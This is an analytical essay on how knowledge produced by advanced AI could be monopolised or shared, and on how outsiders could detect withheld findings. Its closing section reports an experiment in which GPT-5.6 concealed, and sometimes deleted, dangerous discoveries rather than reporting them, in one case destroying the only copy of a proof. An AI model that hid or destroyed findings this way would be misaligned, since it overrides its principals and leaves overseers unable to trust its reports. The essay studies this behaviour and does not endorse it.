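Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But it also narrows the gaps between rivals, which makes it harder for a careful developer to stop and work on safety. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to add controls to a finished system. If it has a year's lead, it can take the six months and still be ahead. If ten rivals are less than six months behind, and each has an independent 80% chance of also waiting (an invented figure), the chance that all ten wait is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

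Openness could even help a small group take power. Bostrom imagines a situation where computing power is plentiful and advanced AI needs only one more idea. If everyone works in secret, each group has to make all the discoveries itself, so a large group's advantage grows faster than its size. If everyone shares, the last idea could come from any group. For example, one group might have 1,000 researchers and ten others 100 each. If secrecy makes a group's chance of winning proportional to the square of its size, the large group wins 91% of the time. If sharing makes the chance proportional to size alone, the large group wins only half the time. In the other half of cases, a team of 100 has the final idea and may decide not to share it.

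If computing power is scarce, publishing methods favours whoever has the most chips. That would keep influence closer to existing wealth and political power, and Bostrom notes that some people would prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough. An inventor with complementary resources can also profit from an idea after giving it away, as when a mining company publishes a technique that lets it reach more of its own ore. Bostrom writes that "even a brief period of exclusive possession of an idea" can be profitable, because its originator can trade on the news before others hear it.

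Bostrom tentatively concludes that openness about code and science has greater downsides as superintelligent AI gets closer, while openness about safety methods and a project's goals is good at any time. A developer could publish freely now and stop later, but then its current openness is not a credible promise to share, because others know it can stop when the knowledge matters most.

The worry about racing applies directly to an extracted insight about how to train AI, but hardly to a blood marker for Alzheimer's disease, which nobody could use to overtake a careful developer. Bostrom's other worry, that attack may take far fewer resources than defence, applies to knowledge such as the recipe for a deadly virus.

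Somebody would have to sort findings into these groups. Bostrom describes a related disagreement about announcing what AI can do, but doesn't settle it. Some people would tell selected audiences that are likely to respond constructively, while others think the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders.

### Letting more people use the model

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends giving several independent groups access to frontier AI, with the choice of groups depending on the capability. For each capability, the last column of the table adds an extracted insight of roughly the same kind.

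| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Comparable insight |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | A weapon design |
| Cyber attack and defence | First those who secure critical systems, then more people | A flaw in common software |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | A way to hide a loyalty in a model |
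| Strategy | Usually everyone, and otherwise several groups, including all political parties | A plan for winning an election |

For the most dangerous capabilities, Forethought prefers giving access to a few trusted groups, with several parties monitoring how each group uses the system. Its reasoning is that the risk of a coup is very high if only one actor has such a capability, while giving it to everyone would include terrorists and hostile states. It warns that giving nobody access is safe only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because otherwise one person might end up with sole access. This could happen in a study-only project if a chief executive could quietly start asking the model questions.

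The rule is harder to apply to insights than to AI systems. A monitor can see what an official asks a model to do, and the developer can close the official's account. But an official who has learned of a software flaw can exploit it without using the model again. The rule works better for political strategy, because a trap loses much of its value once the other party has read about it.

Forethought suggests two reasons why developers might agree to share. Governments can require sharing by law or make it a condition of their contracts. Leaders who do not yet know who will end up with the most powerful AI also have reason to support limits that would protect them if someone else gets it. Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards, though some, such as government oversight, are beyond one person's control.

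These are recommendations, and no company is known to have adopted all of them. Project Glasswing resembled what was recommended for cyber capabilities, except that Anthropic alone chose the defenders.

Companies have been more willing to give researchers access to models they already sell. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported the launch of the largest such programme on 29 July. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI says it does not want the benefits of frontier AI concentrated in a few companies and well-funded laboratories. It planned to admit 10,000 researchers over the summer and reach 100,000 through 2027. Each approved researcher can invite four colleagues, who count towards the total, so the programme might reach as few as 20,000 research groups.

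Participants get access to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, which at launch included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. They can ask the model about genomes or proteins and may get an answer that nobody has had before. They see only its outputs, and they have less access than OpenAI's staff, who in September had a stronger model that no academic could use.

OpenAI chooses the institutions and decides which requests its models refuse, so it also decides what is too dangerous to share. It has good reasons to run the programme, because researchers will tell it where its models fail, and scientists who build their work around ChatGPT may keep using it when they have to pay. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027, a small sum for a company that hoped to be worth over a trillion dollars.

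A stronger rule would limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of the ones it releases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of a plan by the AI Futures Project, counts this rule among the plan's good points because it would spread understanding as well as benefits. The rule would also forbid a study-only strategy, since such a strategy keeps the gap as wide as possible. As a compromise, several outside teams could examine the model's activations in a secure building, each with its own questions. No single team would then control everything people learned from the model, and the model would still do no work.

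### Joint projects between countries

A research programme leaves the company in charge of its model. In a joint project, several countries would own the model together, and each would have some say over what happened to the findings.

People often suggest CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for such a project. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory with the same rule would not have exclusive possession of its findings, even though only its members owned the machines. The rule suits particle physics because a measurement of a new particle is unlikely to help anyone attack another country. An AI laboratory would need exceptions for dangerous findings, which would probably include the findings that give the most power.

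Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different precedent in Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It considers Intelsat a closer match because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be useful for almost everything, and Forethought expects people to use it mainly for commerce rather than for science or war.

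Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the comparison into a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI. The United States would have 52% of the equity and votes, and the other founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, mainly those that stop training frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

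Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would have to win another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Forethought's examples of major decisions are setting the model's basic aims, releasing its weights and deploying it. They don't include publishing a scientific finding, so the United States might be able to decide that alone.

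Another part of the plan does more to prevent one country from monopolising the findings. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a switch to shut them all down. No government could then secretly run or read the model by itself. These safeguards would not cover findings that people had already written down.

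Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a while. Without competitors, the project could pause for several months during a dangerous period and put off harmful uses of AI. Its training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so its lead over outsiders could be bigger than any company's today. In an earlier report, Forethought warned that a single project has less reason to share its best capabilities, because it has no competitors to win customers from, and that outsiders may know too little to check its AI for secret loyalties. In the 2026 plan, Forethought accepts that concentration of power is a serious drawback compared with well-regulated private companies, but responds that nine governments would watch one another.

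The United States has little reason to give up part of a lead it already has. Forethought replies that the partners could share the cost, provide talented people and secure the supply of chips. They could also make threats: the Netherlands, for example, could refuse to sell its machines, which are essential for producing advanced chips. To make the plan more acceptable to the United States, Forethought would give other countries influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. This makes the plan more realistic, but the country most likely to have exclusive possession would give up very little of it. No such project exists, and according to the 2026 plan, its author does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

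*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run outside MAGIC that exceeded a set number of calculations. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴. Training today's frontier models takes far more than that, so the rule would now prevent every leading AI company from training a successor to its current models.

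MAGIC is one of the few proposals that discuss scientific findings directly. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be discoveries from specialised AI systems, perhaps in medicine. Once MAGIC had checked that a discovery was safe, it could share it with every member at almost no cost. But it would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Members would be entitled to a share of the knowledge but unable to see how much MAGIC had withheld. The paper does not explain who would do the vetting or how a country could appeal.

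The institution would divide its scientists into separate groups, disconnect its computers from the internet and threaten leakers with prison. As evidence that this can work, the paper cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed up to 130,000 people. That project was kept secret from the public, but the Soviet Union found out about it. The paper also considers a looser version, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety but be somewhat less secure.

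Countries with no chance of building frontier AI would gain a lot from joining MAGIC. Countries whose companies lead would have to give up that lead in return for protection from a dangerous race. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few others could start with national bans and later combine them in a treaty, but they deliberately leave political feasibility aside. No government has created MAGIC or anything close to it.

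Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies instead of a single institution. Governments would provide most of the funding. The laboratories would develop AI to defend people against dangerous AI. They would share defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities with one another but keep them secret from everyone else. They would pass on safe and useful discoveries, for example in medicine, to universities and companies.

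Sharing within the network would give several laboratories comparable AI, so if one country's democracy collapsed, its new rulers would not have sole control of the technology. The laboratories' rules would forbid them to help anyone seek military or economic dominance. Outsiders would still be excluded, and the network's members would decide which discoveries were safe. Bengio argues that publishing everything would help attackers design attacks that evade the defences. This argument is convincing for a method of detecting cyberattacks, but much less so for a discovery in basic biology that might have some military use.

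Bengio proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories that governments would set up together, because a company with a large lead would have no commercial reason to join. The network doesn't exist, although Bengio now runs one nonprofit laboratory, LawZero. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still argues that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good.

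Countries that are behind could also start a joint project without asking the leader. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends this to "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that probably can't compete alone, and argues that together they could produce frontier models. This would end exclusive possession by adding another owner, without restraining the leader.

The difficulty is computing power. According to the *Blueprint*, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. If every country except the United States and China pooled its computing power, the project would have less than a seventh of the American total. It could still do well, because a project several months behind will rediscover many of the leader's secrets, but it would need to build much more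 computing power to stay close.

### Open research between the United States and China

The most radical current proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would make nearly all research on building frontier AI public. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, published it in July 2026 as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes on an interview with Kokotajlo, one of its principles is that developers should publish how they train their models.

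Under the plan's "total research transparency", developers' code, algorithms and experiments would be open to everyone, and any member of the public could buy computing time to experiment on unfinished models. The weights and activations would stay in a store that no human could view directly. Limiting all information leaving the research data centres to about one megabyte a second would make the weights harder to steal. But a megabyte can hold the text of a long book, so the limit would not stop anyone from taking out a written finding.

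Total transparency would largely end exclusive possession of better ways to train AI, but it would do less about other insights. A drug company that asked a model a brilliant question could keep the answer to itself, although its competitors would have access to the same models and might ask the same question. Transparency would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about two thirds of new algorithms would leak to them, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centres. The group accepts this because it is more worried about bad regulation, and it thinks people can judge the rules better if they can see the research.

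Under the plan, countries would ban practices that most of them considered unsafe, with more powerful countries having more say. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. Each government could also destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. The critic doubts that either would accept this without clear rules for settling disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even a deal with so little structure would be much better than no deal, and invited people to suggest better rules.

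Under the plan, governments would be able to read most of people's exchanges with AI systems to check that nobody is cheating. According to the critic, the plan sets a worldwide limit of 100,000 chips' worth of computing for fully private use, about a millionth of the 100 billion for use without such privacy. A government with this access could collect other people's discoveries as they made them, and would gain exclusive possession of a larger collection than any company has now. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal.

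The plan would otherwise reduce monopoly, because many companies in many countries could catch up, but the leading country might refuse it for that reason. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would get American algorithms and time to close the gap, the two things Washington is least likely to concede. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The plan's supporters can answer that a lead is worth little to a government that loses control of its own AI, but this will persuade only leaders who think that danger is real and close.

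Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that concentration of power was second on the project's list of problems, after loss of control. The scenario is a recommendation and deliberately assumes that governments make good choices. He was encouraged when more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for an international way to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. But agreeing that the world should be able to slow down is much easier than agreeing to publish one's best algorithms, and neither government has accepted the transparency plan.

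### Sharing the proceeds

A company could keep its knowledge secret and share only the profits from it. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they exceed a set share of the world's total economic output. The company would owe nothing unless AI made it more profitable than any company in history.

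Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion in profit would pay 20% of the $800 billion above that, or $160 billion, while one that made $1 trillion would pay nothing.

Such a promise costs little today because the windfall may never come, and it could win the company some goodwill. The company also doesn't have to decide which findings are too dangerous to share, since it doesn't have to reveal any. But the promise compensates people only for exclusive knowledge that earns money. They would get nothing when an intelligence service secretly breaks a rival's codes or a president follows a model's plan for staying in office, because neither makes a profit. No leading AI company appears to have made a binding promise of this kind.

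Forethought's plan for an international project would give countries a share of the equity instead. It would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, with half of that split equally between them and half split by population. If there were 150 such countries and the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, a country with 80 million people, 1% of the eligible population, would receive $333 million from the equal split and $500 million from the population split, or about $10 per person in total.

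These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate the countries' sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would get none of this, and members would refuse to trade AI-related products with them. Forethought presents the arrangement as a way to reward basic safety. It would also give members powerful leverage over countries that came to depend on the AI, because those countries could lose access if they broke the members' rules.

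Sharing profits can still make a monopoly less dangerous. Bostrom suggests that rival developers own stock in one another, since a developer that profits from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety to beat it. Owning a share in a model or data centre might also stop a government from stealing or attacking it. This works only while the government expects to be paid, and a project with a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying.

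## How could outsiders tell what is being held back?

A company that had promised to publish its findings, or to share what it earned from them, could leave out its most valuable finding. To catch this, outsiders would have to find out whether a model exists, what it can do, and what people have learned from it. The model's existence is the easiest to establish, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and many staff. Measuring its abilities requires access to it. But what people have learned from it may fit in one researcher's notes, and no test of the model will show whether those notes exist.

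### What release reveals

Once a company releases a model, many outsiders start testing it. METR (2026) relied on this when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted it because, after the model's release, METR's own tests found the model incapable of such research in key fields and nobody publicly reported otherwise.

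Outsiders can't infer anything from a lack of public reports about an unreleased model. Its owner also has reasons to understate what it has, because rivals who think they are level with it have less reason to hurry or steal, and regulators have less reason to step in. But a company about to sell shares may prefer to exaggerate, so hints about secret breakthroughs aren't reliable either.

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk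 Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the private report also described its estimate as more likely too high than too low. Still, the public learned how close the figure was to two only because an outsider had seen the private version.

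### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in the company's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

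METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, mostly done before this announcement, gives an idea of what such access can reveal. METR learned which unreleased models existed and when most employees had been able to start using them. That information alone matters, because adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

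METR had Anthropic's own test scores as evidence of the models' abilities. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, though the companies approved what it could disclose.

METR also learned a good deal about how Anthropic builds AI, which was the subject of the November assessment, but it did not try to list what Claude had discovered about biology or encryption. Most of the best evidence it collected is missing from the public report because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but it wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

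Members of the British Parliament are now trying to see the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason for not publishing something is not a reason for withholding it from a parliamentary committee. That seems right if the aim is to keep the information from rival AI companies, although each extra reader could leak it.

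Evaluators can leak too, and one that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, long independent tasks, laboratory planning and hacking, all of which concern what the model can do. In mid-November 2026, it announced agreements to work more closely with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask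 for publication to be delayed. A company may have a dangerous cyber capability to itself for about six months, so a three-month delay would cover half of that time.

Goodfire, which helped find the possible Alzheimer's marker, knows how to extract knowledge from a model's internals. It can look for such knowledge at OpenAI only if the agreed scope of its evaluation allows it. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to keep that scope narrow, because an evaluator who found a valuable insight would then have it too.

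An evaluator could instead search the records of what a company's models have done. Suppose the models complete N research jobs, k of which contain an important finding that the company has hidden. An evaluator who reads n jobs chosen at random finds at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If there are three hidden findings, an evaluator who reads 2% of the jobs has a 6% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to read about 63% of the jobs and recognise a discovery in a field they may not be expert in. Software could do most of the reading, but the evaluator would then have to trust it.

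Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the industry is ready for audits and writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. No leading company is known to sign a regular statement that it has disclosed every important discovery its models have made, so auditors have no such claim to test either.

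### Audits, laws and whistleblowers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check. An audit of controls could establish which models a company has and who may use them. It might also confirm that the company keeps records of its models' work, but auditors could confirm that without learning what the work produced.

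Governments also test some models before release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the American government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out, however, that companies need not act on what government evaluators find. Pre-release tests would also miss any model under a study-only strategy, because its owner never intends to release it.

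California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential. Officials may learn from them that a powerful unreleased model exists and something about its abilities, but the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that secretly learned how to read its rivals' messages would probably not have to report it.

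SB 53 also prohibits companies from punishing employees who raise certain safety concerns, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or breaking this law. A company mathematician who told a newspaper about unpublished proofs would not be protected, because the mathematician doesn't work on safety, a newspaper isn't on the list of recipients, and withholding proofs neither creates such a danger nor breaks this law.

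A whistleblower can reveal a finding without the owner's permission, which no evaluator or auditor working under a contract can do. Outsiders heard that solutions to open problems were being held back before OpenAI acknowledged having more than 100 of them. Whistleblower protection could cover any employee who reports that a company has misled its regulator about what its models have found. The employee could describe the finding in general terms, for example by reporting that a recipe for a weapon exists without disclosing it.

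Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would legally compel the company to hand over documents, which could include written findings. It works best when somebody already knows roughly what to ask for, as Byrne does with the METR report, and a whistleblower may be the only person who can tell them what that is.

### Signs visible from outside

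Without help from an insider, outsiders have to rely on side effects.

| Sign | What it might reveal | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy computing use without a new product | A large unreleased model | More customers for existing models, or a failed training run |
| Patents in an unexpected field | A finding the owner now wants to exploit openly | A new research team or a purchase from another company |
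| Unexplained commercial success | A finding that someone is using | Luck, better managers or a rival's mistakes |
| Sudden silence in a research field | Results that someone considers valuable or dangerous | Lost funding or a change of fashion |

Outsiders can learn little about particular findings from computing use. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's published mathematics cost only $100 to $1,000 per result, which would be too little to notice in a data centre's electricity bill. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, by which time most leads in AI have disappeared, and an owner who wants secrecy may never file one.

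Luck produces many impressive records. If 1,000 investment funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 of them would beat it five years in a row without knowing anything special.

Outsiders have inferred a major secret from a halt in publication at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The halt was noticeable because physicists had been publishing freely until then. AI companies already keep so much of their research private that it would be hard to notice them withholding more.

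A simple calculation shows how many false alarms to expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company in 100 is hiding a major finding, and that a given sign appears at 80% of such companies and at 10% of the others. The chance that a company showing the sign has something to hide is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%

A second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise this to about 39%. Real signs are rarely independent, since a company preparing an ordinary new product might both use more computing power and stop publishing. Such evidence could justify an inspection, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company.

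### Findings a model keeps from its owner

When outsiders question a company about what its models have found, the company itself may not know, as an experiment in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) suggests. The researchers told four models to act as an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation, and the report was the only message it could send. They also told the models that such reports often leaked to the military.

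Each test included one main finding and two or three others from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). In each field, five of the eight main findings were dual-use, meaning that people could use them for good or harm. The instructions never described a finding as dangerous. One simply said that the agent had found a fast way to factor numbers and had verified it on 4,096-bit numbers. The model had to infer that this would break much of today's encryption.

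GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when told about the leaks. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the finding and did not report it. In one of these, it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The other models (OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) rarely deleted the finding and always said so when they did.

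The discoveries were fictional, and the warning about the military was a strong hint that reporting them could do harm. The 93% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 hides real results from its users. The large difference between models suggests that developers can change this behaviour. But GPT-5.6 was publicly available, and nobody had asked it to conceal anything.

A model that withholds knowledge it has classified as too risky might refuse to give an army a way to break codes, which some people might welcome. It might also keep a hospital from ever learning about a discovery that could have saved patients. In both cases the model, rather than its owner or a government, would determine who got the knowledge.

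If real research agents behaved like this, a company could honestly but wrongly tell an auditor that its model had found nothing important. The company could reduce the risk by keeping copies of every file its agents create and comparing them with the agents' reports. Tools that read activations might also help, since Concept Lens has already found a contradiction that a model detected but left out of its answer.

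Under strict microscope AI, the model being studied writes no reports and has no files to delete. But a company that used AI agents to study the model would depend on their reports, and an agent could leave out the most dangerous thing it found.
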